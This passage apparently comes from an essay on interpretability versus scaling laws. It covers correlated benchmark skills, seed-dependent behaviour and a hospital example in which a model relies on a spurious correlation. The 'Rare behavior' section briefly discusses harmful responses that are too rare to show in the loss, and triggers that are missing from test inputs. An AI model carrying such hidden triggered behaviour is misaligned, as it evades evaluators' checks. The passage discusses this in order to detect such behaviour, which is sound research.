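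The skills may not be independent. If the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation becomes

42.5 × √(1/m + (1 − 1/m)ρ).

For m = 100 and ρ = 0.2, this is about 19 points, and adding more skills hardly reduces it.

Some skills do appear to vary together across training runs. For example, the Qwen runs that never learned the answer format did badly on the whole test. A benchmark that combines many unrelated tasks is therefore a better candidate for forecasting than one whose questions all depend on a single ability. Researchers can find out which kind a benchmark is by training a model from several random seeds and seeing which scores rise and fall together. They do not have to examine the models' internals for this, but the largest models are too expensive to train repeatedly.

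### Rare behavior

When a behavior depends on the seed, the condition in Woodward's definition fails, because two models with the same architecture, data and training recipe behave differently. Regularities in the loss are then no reason to leave the models' internals unstudied. They are also no reason to do so for harmful responses that are too rare to change the loss measurably.

Studying circuits wouldn't necessarily reveal these behaviors. A rare response may depend on features that an autoencoder fails to separate, or on a circuit that researchers have no reason to inspect. Searching a model's internals has an advantage over sampling its outputs when the test inputs lack the trigger but the mechanism is visible in the weights. How often that happens in large models is an empirical question. Since the universality argument fails, both methods remain options, and researchers need to test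 each on the model they are studying.

### How a model produced an answer

Large-scale laws cannot explain how a model reached an answer, even when they hold perfectly, because that is a question about one system, like a question about one buckled strut.

Suppose two models read the same hospital record and recommend the same medicine, one because of the patient's symptoms and the other because of the hospital's name, which happened to correlate with that treatment in the training data. Any law that covers both models has to leave out this difference, but a doctor who asks why a model recommended the medicine wants to know it.

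A tester could discover that the model relies on the hospital's name by changing the name and seeing whether the recommendation changes, without looking inside the model. That works if someone suspects the name. But a record contains hundreds of other details, and combinations of them may matter even when single ones do not. With an internal account of which parts of the record the model used, the tester would know what to change and could then check whether the account was right.
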